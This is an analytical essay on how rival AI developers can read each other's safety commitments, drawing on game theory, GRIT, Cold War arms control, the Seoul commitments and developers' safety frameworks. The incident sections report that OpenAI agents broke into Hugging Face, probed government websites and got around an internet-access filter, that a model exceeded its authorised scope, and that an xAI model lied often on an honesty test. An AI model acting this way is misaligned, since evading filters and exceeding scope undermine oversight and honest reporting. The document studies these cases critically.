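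A broken step changes a rival's beliefs much more than a kept one. A sincere developer breaks an easy step with probability 0.05 and a pretender with probability 0.2, so one broken step divides the rival's odds that the developer is sincere by four, and the developer must keep about eight more to make up for it. Long sequences therefore put sincere developers at a disadvantage. About 37% of them would break at least one of nine easy steps, but only about 10% would break at least one of two hard steps. Slightly more pretenders would keep both hard steps (16%) than all nine easy ones (13%). The main disadvantage of hard steps is that a sincere developer loses more if its rival exploits them.

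### When a pretender waits for the last step

The calculation above treats each step as a separate test, as if a pretender decided each time whether to keep its word. But a pretender that plans ahead may keep its word at all the early steps and break it only at the last and most valuable one. Its early conduct would then be identical to a sincere developer's.

Suppose half of all pretenders are patient in this way and keep the early steps as reliably as sincere developers do. After nine easy steps, the rival's probability that the developer is sincere rises only to 0.41. Further steps eventually expose the careless pretenders but never the patient ones, so the probability can never exceed 0.46. If more than about 21% of pretenders are patient, no number of early steps will raise this rival's probability to 2/3.

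A pretender often has good reason to wait before racing. The version of the game where racing against a rival that paces is worth 5 can be split into two stages with equal stakes, where the rival paces in the second stage only if the developer paced in the first. A pretender that races immediately gets 5 in the first stage and 2 in the second, an average of 3.5. One that paces first and then races gets 4 and then 5, an average of 4.5. Racing immediately is better only if the first stage carries more than three quarters of the stakes. A smaller first step therefore gives a pretender less reason to reveal itself by racing.

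*Building rational cooperation on their own*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, describes a trade-off in dividing the stakes between two stages. Moving some of the stakes from the first stage to the second encourages people to cooperate in the first, because they risk less and have more to gain later. But it also makes their early cooperation a weaker sign of what they will do next, and makes betrayal in the second stage more tempting. The best first step is therefore smaller than the second, but not as small as possible.

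The power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe is the same difficulty between states. A cautious rival should therefore give most weight to early steps that reduce what the other side could gain by cheating at the end. For example, a developer that hands some of its computing power to an outside body has less to race with later, even if it is willing to wait.

### Experiments with rising stakes

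Nikolov (2015), in *One Step at a Time*, registered an experiment that he ran with Maoliang Ye, Jie Zheng and Sam Asher on 256 people at Renmin University of China in Beijing. Participants played an assurance game in groups. In each period, each member contributed either a set number of points, the stake, or nothing, and members earned a return only if everyone contributed. Some groups faced a high stake in all 12 periods. Others had a low stake for six periods and then the high one. In a third set of groups, the stake rose a little in each of the first six periods and reached the same high level in the seventh.

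By the last period, 61.1% of the groups whose stakes rose gradually coordinated successfully, compared with 33.3% of the groups whose stakes started low and then jumped, and 16.7% of the groups whose stakes were high from the start. Starting with low stakes helped somewhat, but groups did much better when the later increases were also small.

The researchers then mixed everyone into new groups. People who had experienced gradually rising stakes were 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute at first, but they became less willing when their new partners did not reward them. They seem to have extended their trust to strangers and then revised it. Because nobody in this game could profit by letting the others down, it tests whether small steps can overcome mutual doubt, but not whether they reveal who is only pretending to cooperate.

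Andreoni and his co-authors used a two-stage prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does gain by betraying a partner. In each stage, a player could keep some tokens or give a partner three times as many. The total number of tokens across the two stages was always the same. In five sessions, a computer divided the total between the stages. In three others, each partner proposed a division and the computer picked one of the two. Each session had 22 people, who played 20 or 40 rounds and changed partners every round.

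Pairs earned most when about two thirds of the stakes were in the second stage, whether they or the computer had chosen the division. Many players discovered this as they played. In the 20-round sessions, 36% proposed to start small on average in the first six rounds, and 54% did so in the last six. In the 40-round session, the share rose from 45% to 64%. But when the computer set the division, cooperation remained low in second stages with high stakes, which is where a player who had only feigned cooperation until then would do the damage.

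Pairs also earned about 10% more in the last ten rounds when the players, not the computer, chose the division. This is partly because the computer picked many bad divisions, but among roughly equal divisions the difference was about 19%. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that players learned something about a partner's character from the division the partner proposed. In the later rounds, players cooperated more after finding out that their partner had also proposed a fairly even split. If people read AI companies' promises in the same way, they will judge how serious a developer is about later steps by the size of its first one.

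### Graduated reciprocation

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed ending the nuclear arms race through small steps, a strategy he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. At a student disarmament meeting covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he defined a unilateral initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and that the other side can copy. His examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

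Under Osgood's rules, a government announces each initiative before carrying it out, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form. It keeps the initiatives going for a long time even if the other side doesn't respond or causes trouble elsewhere. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), by the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, explains that the steps must be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country that takes them, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary answers with a comparable step, the first country takes a bigger one.

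GRIT's rules make small steps more informative. When a government announces a step in advance, its adversary knows what to look for and does not mistake a concession for a budget cut. The government is also embarrassed if it fails to follow through. If it continues without a reply, it gives up more every month, and a government that only wanted a quick favour would probably stop. But an insincere government can undo a reversible step as easily as a sincere one, so GRIT protects the country that uses it better than it tests that country's sincerity.

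People respond well to this strategy in the laboratory. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors and had them play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it followed GRIT, copied the participant's last move (tit-for-tat) or always cooperated. Both cooperators and competitors responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Constant cooperation may have failed because participants saw no penalty for exploiting it.

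Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, had 80 people play a six-choice game described as an arms race. GRIT produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and it did best when the simulated opponent also communicated with the participant. In another experiment, with 96 people, a version of GRIT that included some retaliation worked even when participants moved second and could safely exploit each concession. This result is encouraging for a company that has to announce its restraint before its rivals decide what to do.

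The experimenters had programmed all these simulated opponents to be conciliatory. The experiments therefore show that people will respond to a sincere sequence of steps, but they might have responded the same way to an opponent who took the same steps insincerely.

### Kennedy's steps in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 20 June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to ban tests everywhere except underground, and his government signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with the United States and Britain on 5 August. Bunn credits Kennedy's initiative with leading directly to the treaty.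 He adds that both sides later made reciprocal cuts in fissile material production, defence budgets and troops in Central Europe, some of them under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

Kennedy's first step was easy. The United States had carried out a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could have resumed testing, so an insincere president might well have made the same announcement. The treaty did more to change American minds, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Even then, Kennedy had to assure senators and military leaders that the United States would continue a vigorous programme of underground tests. The treaty was evidence of restraint in one kind of testing, and both countries went on building weapons.

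Historians have other explanations for the treaty. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and the Soviet Union's open quarrel with China gave Khrushchev a reason to improve relations with the West. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, and Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators in Moscow before Kennedy spoke. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the ban as part of a wider settlement that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. On these accounts, the speech may have sped up an agreement that both governments already wanted. This fits the assurance game, where reassurance helps only sides that would prefer mutual restraint, but it makes the 1963 steps weak evidence that GRIT can win over a determined opponent.

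### Gorbachev's steps from 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev's first concessions persuaded few people in Washington. In April 1985, a month after taking power, he froze the deployment of SS-20 missiles in Europe, and American officials replied that this preserved a large Soviet advantage. They also dismissed his moratorium on nuclear tests that August. A hostile Soviet leader could have ordered the same freeze without giving up much, since hundreds of the missiles were already in place.

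The later steps were much harder for an insincere government to copy. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles, compared with about 850 for the United States, and to let American inspectors watch. In May 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. Later that month in Moscow, President Ronald Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another time.

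On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever other countries did. The cuts included six tank divisions in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A Soviet government planning a surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed those divisions, so giving them up would have been a much greater sacrifice for it than for a government that only wanted to defend itself. Kydd's theory of reassurance, described above, favours concessions of this kind.

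Gorbachev's increasingly large concessions over several years had persuaded Reagan, but not yet his successor's team. Brent Scowcroft, who became George H. W. Bush's national security adviser the following month, suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance, and the new administration spent its first months reviewing its policy.

A rival explanation is that economic decline pushed the Soviet Union to retrench, as Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). A hostile government short of money might also have cut its army, so the cuts are weaker evidence of peaceful intentions. But such a government would probably have cut its garrisons in the interior first and kept the tank divisions nearest to West Germany, so the choice of which troops to cut is still informative. Some historians give more credit to Reagan's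 military build-up, which they argue made competition too expensive, or to his personal meetings with Gorbachev. The meetings make the effect of the concessions especially hard to isolate, because Reagan was forming an opinion of Gorbachev as a person during the same years.

*Just GRIT and Bear It*, a paper from the Italian international affairs institute IAI, describes Bush as a later user of Osgood's approach. In September 1991 he announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev announced matching measures eight days later. In 1985, neither government would have risked such large steps without a treaty.

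### Safety policies that tighten with capability

Under many developers' safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a more capable model triggers the next set of safeguards. In March 2025, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described some of Anthropic's triggers. Anthropic would add security protections before releasing a model that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. It would respond similarly to a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or that sped up AI development too much.

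The next step in GRIT depends on the other side's reply, but in these policies it depends on the developer's own test results. This should make the developer more careful even if its rivals ignore it, but it also lets the developer largely decide when the next step is due.

The steps also come slowly. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and first applied the third level of protections to a model in May 2025, 20 months later. At that pace, a rival that needed to see nine new levels would have to wait 15 years. Meanwhile, it can look for other evidence, such as whether Anthropic tests each new model as it promised, but a developer that was only pretending to be committed could do most of these things more easily than add a level.

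Missed steps would hurt the developer's reputation more than kept ones would help it. One example is Anthropic's overdue definition of its fourth safety level, which still lacked the promised early-warning tests in May 2025, according to Obsolete. Anthropic regards that promise as outdated, but a rival that saw this as a failure to keep an easy commitment would want to see about eight easy commitments kept before returning to its previous estimate of Anthropic.

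Safety commitments are hardest to trust at the highest level, where the strictest safeguards apply to the most capable models and a developer has the most to lose by delaying or restricting them. A developer that never intended to keep its commitments could follow the policy at every lower level and then abandon it at the highest, or rewrite it beforehand, as developers have done with some of these policies. Compliance at the lower levels is therefore mainly evidence that a developer is not careless.

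### The 14-day wait as a first step

Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as "first steps" towards the law he proposes, and hopes to formalise them over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that, besides the 14-day wait and the postponed training run, the company has delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

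The wait starts again with each new frontier model, so rivals could in principle see Anthropic keep or break its word several times a year. Anthropic's September and November releases came 48 days apart, and if new frontier models appeared at that rate, nine waits would take about 14 months. The waits would count only if rivals could see them, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has not said anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

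If new models arrive about every seven weeks, a 14-day wait leaves Anthropic about five weeks to use each one to improve later models before the next arrives. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the next model would arrive before the wait ended, so Anthropic could never use its newest model for this work. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends, and not every release advances the frontier, but a developer that easily keeps a 14-day promise may find a 60-day one very hard. A record of keeping the shorter wait would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic would keep the longer one.

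The experiments also suggest that such a large jump is a poor way to build trust. In Beijing, groups that went straight from a low stake to a high one succeeded only about half as often as those that climbed gradually. Players in the American experiment earned most when the first stage was about half as large as the second, which would correspond to an initial wait of 30 to 45 days. Games with tokens cannot set a timetable for AI development, but a schedule with intermediate steps, announced in advance, would be more convincing than a hope to do more. Rivals could see whether Anthropic keeps its promises as they become harder to keep, and a cancelled step would clearly warn them.

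A law that imposed the longer wait on every frontier company could solve the problem of the last step, because a pretender that had voluntarily waited 14 days could not legally drop out when the wait grew to 60. Rivals would then rely more on the law's enforcement than on Anthropic's good faith. If Congress does nothing, a pretender will have gained a reputation for restraint with a small sacrifice. Lifland also values the 14 days as practice for this kind of pacing, a benefit that does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

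His group would take a much larger first step. It recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Like Osgood's initiatives, the pause would come before any agreement and could be reversed, but it would put far more of the American lead at risk. The group accepts that risk because it thinks making AI safe will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States could be confident of keeping its lead.

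Even Amodei, who rejects a pause, thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. If he is right, small steps may take too long, because a company could reach the point where racing is most valuable before its rivals have seen it take enough easy steps to trust it.

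## Commitments that come late

A rival that cannot wait to see a developer keep a series of small promises can still learn from when it keeps the first one. A developer that never wanted to publish a safety policy is more likely to publish it late, even if the delay doesn't change the text. The more often sincere developers also miss such deadlines, the less a rival should infer from a missed one.

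A rival might think that a developer is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, and that 80% of sincere developers and 40% of pretenders meet their deadline. Out of 100 sincere developers and 100 pretenders, 20 sincere developers and 60 pretenders would then be late, so the probability that a late developer is sincere is 20/80, or 25%. If the work is harder, and only 40% of sincere developers and 30% of pretenders finish on time, 60 sincere developers and 70 pretenders would be late, and the probability falls only to 60/130, or about 46%.

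| Share of developers that meet the deadline | Probability of sincerity if met | Probability of sincerity if missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of sincere developers, 40% of pretenders | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 40% of sincere developers, 30% of pretenders | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Lateness is therefore telling only where sincere developers are usually punctual.

The rival can keep learning about the developer's sincerity after the deadline. In the first case, suppose that half of the sincere developers that are still late deliver in any given month, but only a fifth of the pretenders do. Each month without delivery multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.5/0.8, so after three months the probability of sincerity has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.08. Delivery in the first month after the deadline would raise it from 0.25 to 0.45, while delivery in the fourth would raise it from 0.08 to only 0.17. At these rates, keeping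 the promise late never brings the probability back to 0.5.

### Why a developer may be late

A developer may be late because it is reluctant, the work is hard, it is waiting for its rivals to move, or it is bargaining. The calculation above does not distinguish between these causes, but they predict different behaviour after the deadline.

A reluctant developer tends to deliver under pressure, and then only the minimum. A developer held up by technical difficulty can publish the parts it has finished, explain what is missing and set a new date. A developer can also falsely claim that the work is hard, but competitors who have done the same work will know whether that is plausible.

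A sincere developer may wait for its rivals to act first, as in the assurance game, but if that is its only reason for delay, it should act soon after they do. If every developer waits for the others, none will act, which is one reason to give them all the same deadline. Once most have met it, a developer that is still late can no longer say that it is waiting for the others.

### Delay as a sign of bargaining strength

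A developer that is negotiating over shared rules may hold back its agreement to get better terms. Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, modelled bargainers who choose how long to wait between offers, and found that they can signal the strength of their position by waiting. Cramton, in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, explains that this signal is credible because someone who expects to gain a lot from a deal loses more by postponing it. A long wait is therefore evidence that the person can do without the deal.

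Suppose a seller owns something worthless to him, and a buyer values it at either 10 or 4. Only the buyer knows which. If the seller also knew, they would split the gain equally, at a price of 5 or 2. A buyer who values it at 10 gains 5 by paying 5 immediately. She could instead pretend to value it at 4, wait, and pay 2, for a gain of 8. But if each week of waiting makes any deal worth 5% less, that gain shrinks to about 4.8 after ten weeks, so she would rather pay 5 at the start. A buyer who values it at 4 would lose 1 by paying 5, but gains about 1.2 by waiting ten weeks and paying 2. So if a buyer waits ten weeks, the seller can believe that she values it at 4.

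When developers negotiate over safety rules, the sincere one is usually like a buyer who values a deal highly. It dislikes racing, and every month without rules is another month of it, so it has more reason to accept terms that hurt it. A developer that cares little about the rules can hold out for weaker ones. Rivals can then infer from its slowness that it doesn't need an agreement, but not whether it would keep one after signing.

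Rivals can learn much from a developer's willingness to wait only if the developer loses something by waiting. A developer that leads the field and keeps training during the talks loses nothing, so rivals learn little from its patience except that it is ahead.

Cramton modeled bargaining in which neither side knows how much the other wants the deal. In one equilibrium, both sides at first refuse to make an offer, and each becomes more pessimistic as the other stays silent. They reach a deal whenever one would benefit both, but only after a delay that hurts both. Two developers that would each welcome a joint pause could similarly spend months taking each other's silence for lack of interest. Cramton notes that the model has a continuum of equilibria, so it shows how delay can carry information, not that it always will.

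### What people infer from slow decisions

Experiments on decision speed deal with much shorter delays. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand gave participants a chance to help someone at their own expense. The researchers recorded whether participants chose to check the exact cost before deciding in one experiment, and how long they considered the cost in the other. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they reached the decision. Observers trusted these helpers more than those who had calculated first, and these helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

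Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich studied bargaining in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (2023). Buyers took longer to reject an offer when they would have gained more by accepting it. A seller who noticed a slow refusal could therefore guess that the price was attractive and hold firm. This gave buyers a reason to disguise their hesitation, but they did so in only some conditions.

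A slow reply suggests that the buyer values the deal less in Admati and Perry's model, where she holds out on purpose, but more in this experiment, where she is undecided. A rival that sees a developer take a long time over a safety commitment has to work out whether the developer is holding out or undecided.

Findings about decisions made in seconds apply only loosely to decisions that take months, because a six-month delay may reflect legal review, unfinished tests and a board that meets once a quarter, rather than one person's hesitation. Jordan and her co-authors found that people trust those who help without checking what it will cost, but a company that agreed to stop training without working out the cost would probably look careless. A company can also make a slow decision look fast by choosing when to announce that it has started considering it. The idea most likely to apply to companies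 is that a long deliberation suggests a close decision. If a developer's leaders argued for half a year before accepting a safety rule, a fairly small change in the market might lead them to drop it.

### The Seoul deadline

The best natural test of whether AI developers meet their commitments on time began in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised, among other things, to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from December 2025, show how the sixteen companies did.

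| Original signatories | Around the deadline | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Framework published | Framework published |
| xAI | Draft only | Framework published |
| IBM, Samsung | Related document, but no framework for severe risks | Not among companies with a framework |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Nothing published | Not among companies with a framework |

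Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, so meeting the deadline is not evidence of their sincerity. Of the thirteen companies that still had to produce one, six (46%) published on time. If half of all developers were sincere, the first pair of rates in the earlier example would give 60% and the second pair 35%. Thirteen companies are too few to estimate these rates reliably, but the result suggests that a rival should moderately lower its estimate of a developer's sincerity after a missed Seoul deadline, by an amount between those implied by the two pairs.

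Cohere, a start-up, managed to produce a framework, so the larger companies that missed the deadline can't easily blame difficulty. Inflection and Samsung had better reasons. Most of Inflection's staff had moved to Microsoft before the company signed, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices, which is far from the most dangerous kind. Mistral has less of an excuse because training large models is its main business.

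Four more companies joined after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. The UK government added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Magic had a policy by the deadline. Nvidia's was missing from METR's early list, but METR (2025) linked to it in March, so it was at most a few weeks late. 01.AI and Minimax had published nothing by December, when twelve of the twenty companies had published policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) gives the same total.

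Companies that met the deadline did not necessarily fulfil the commitment well. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded all sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and concluded that ten had failed to fulfil some part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarised the results as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short.

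Later grades provide a rough check on whether meeting the deadline predicted safety performance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's safety index gave failing grades to xAI, which had produced only a draft by the deadline, and Mistral, which had produced nothing. Anthropic came first with a C+. But the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all met the 2025 deadline, had since weakened or dropped promises to pause.

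A safety framework published today is weaker evidence of a developer's sincerity than one published in February 2025, because since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### xAI's missed date

xAI (2025) issued its draft on the day of the deadline and promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. The draft was to apply only to future models not yet in development, so it placed no limits on anything the company was then selling or building. xAI published the next version on 20 August, 102 days late.

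xAI's delay has few innocent explanations. Nine of the other signatories had already published, so xAI was not waiting for others to go first, and it could have copied much from their documents. It may have had too few people working on safety, but a company decides how many to hire.

xAI's conduct after publishing its August framework makes difficulty an even less plausible explanation for the delay. The framework said xAI would deploy a system only if the system lied less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI justified this by saying the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A developer that had spent the extra months working out a rule it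 could follow would probably not have needed an exception within a week. The company updated the framework in December 2025 and June 2026, but by December it had California's law to comply with.

### Google's late model card

Google's case is less clear, because its promise had no date. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. According to a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI, a Google product head explained on 3 April that the release was "experimental". Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the model. On 28 April it added that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that the card was only six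 pages long and that a fuller report seems to have followed in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. In April, it had declined to say whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Fortune (2025) noted that critics also thought Google had broken its 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models.

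Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and it eventually did. PauseAI accepts that the late model card broke only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment, but it considers Google's silence about government testers an outright violation of another promise, to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. Publishing a report late is also less serious than testing late. Google said in April that it had tested the model before release, and if so, the delay kept outsiders uninformed but did not expose users to an untested model. The lawmakers asked Google to publish future reports on a set timetable, to say who tested each model and when, and to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Such rules would make a late report easy to recognise, and Google could not excuse one by calling the model experimental.

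Other developers' safety reporting had similar gaps, which limits what rivals can infer from Google's lateness. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. If most leading developers treat such reports as optional, a missing report is better evidence of the industry's habits than of Google's in particular.

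### Late signers of the White House commitments

Companies can also be late to make a promise. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two team members scored every company separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

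OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, and the average was 53%. The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%, though the individual scores listed for the September group average closer to 43%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices fitted the commitments better.

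The kind of company probably affects the scores more than the date it signed. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and they had the six highest scores. Inflection, the only July signer outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, the same as four of the September signers. Some of the later signers do little model development of their own, so a promise to protect model weights suited them poorly. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security.

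The scores also measure what companies disclose, not what they do. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it gets a zero, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A rival should lower its estimate of a late signer only a little on this evidence, and hardly at all once it knows how the company actually behaves.

### Restraint after an incident

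A developer may also pause only after something has gone wrong. A rival can learn nothing about the developer's sincerity from a pause that any developer would have had to make, but it can learn from how much longer or broader the pause is than the incident required.

Suppose a rival starts with a 0.5 probability that a developer is sincere about safety. Suppose also that every developer would pause for the two weeks it takes to repair a fault, but that 60% of sincere developers and 20% of pretenders would still be paused after six weeks. The first two weeks don't change the rival's estimate, but a six-week pause raises it to 0.75. The rival can draw this conclusion only if it knows how long the repair takes. If the repair takes six weeks, the developer had to pause that long anyway, so the pause isn't evidence of sincerity.

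OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how hard it is to work out the least that a developer only pretending to care about safety would do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI was also dealing with a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities it thought might be critical. A pretender would very likely also have paused for a couple of weeks after a public attack on another company.

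The September pause went further. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, as almost any developer would have. It also paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. If that account is right, more of the pause was forced, because OpenAI had to worry about how the government would respond.

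OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. In its 30 November statement, OpenAI wrote in the past tense that it had paused to do safety and security work "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure for the cost and no end date for the pause. Without that date, rivals cannot tell how much longer the pause lasted than the repairs. They can give OpenAI some credit for the pause's breadth, since it stopped work on models not involved in the 20 September incident.

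The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra may be better evidence. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders could not see those tests, so a pretender might have released the model and hoped nothing would go wrong. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and after that summer another public incident would have badly damaged OpenAI. A pretender that thought a few months ahead could well have made the same decision.

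## Partial, conditional and revised commitments

A developer can meet every deadline and still do less than its rivals expected if it exempted part of its business from the promise, attached a condition that was never met, or rewrote the promise before it was due. The best clue to the developer's motives is usually what it saved by doing so.

### Exemptions

Suppose a safety code contains an easy rule and a burdensome one, and a rival starts with a probability of 0.5 that a developer is sincere. If 30% of sincere developers and 30% of insincere ones refuse the easy rule, the rival learns nothing from a refusal. If 10% of sincere developers and 70% of insincere ones refuse the burdensome rule, a refusal lowers the probability to about 0.13, and acceptance raises it to 0.75. A rival therefore learns most from an exemption when it covers exactly the burdensome part of the code. But sincere developers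 also refuse burdensome rules that make nobody safer, so the rival has to consider what the rule would have achieved.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help makers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that the rest would harm innovation. Meta declined to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

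The chapters xAI refused would have required it to document its models and respect copyright when it gathers training data. These demands are burdensome for a company that wants to keep its data secret, and in December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers describe their training data. Neither chapter has much to do with catastrophic risk, so the refusal shows that xAI dislikes disclosure but doesn't show that it is insincere about safety. Its signature on the safety chapter is also weak evidence about its sincerity, because the Act imposes safety duties on the most capable models whether or not their developers sign. For the same reason, Meta gained no exemption from the law by refusing, and it probably would have signed if it had wanted only to look responsible.

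xAI's exemption for its coding model, described in the previous section, is much more informative, because it covered exactly the product that would have failed the company's limit on lying. Gallagher argues that the exemption was also the wrong way round, since losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the same test, just under the limit of 50%. The limit may have pushed xAI to build a more honest model, or xAI may have adjusted the model until it passed.

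A developer can also create an exemption by interpreting its own rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. A rival should be wary of this exemption, because no one can establish when it ends if the ability can't be measured.

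Google promises to run new risk evaluations when an update materially improves a model. The same month, it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes, that its evaluations of the older model still applied, but later said it had run additional ones.

Anthropic limited its legal exposure in a similar way. Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, it published a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law and left its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy. Breaking a promise does a company the most damage when a state can enforce it, and Anthropic avoided that risk for its strictest promises. But most companies' lawyers would recommend this separation. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for legal requirements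 and kept practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Since careful and careless companies have the same reason to separate the documents, a rival learns more from that choice about the law than about either developer.

### Promises that bind only if rivals act

Anthropic (2026) describes the rules in its early Responsible Scaling Policy as if-then commitments, in which more capable models triggered stricter safeguards. The condition is the capability of the developer's own model, so rivals' behaviour cannot determine whether it is met.

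Other promises bind only if rivals act. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends such promises for measures that would help if every leading laboratory adopted them but would be burdensome and ineffective for one laboratory alone. Each laboratory would promise to adopt the measure if it were assured that all the others would do the same, and would explain what assurance it would accept.

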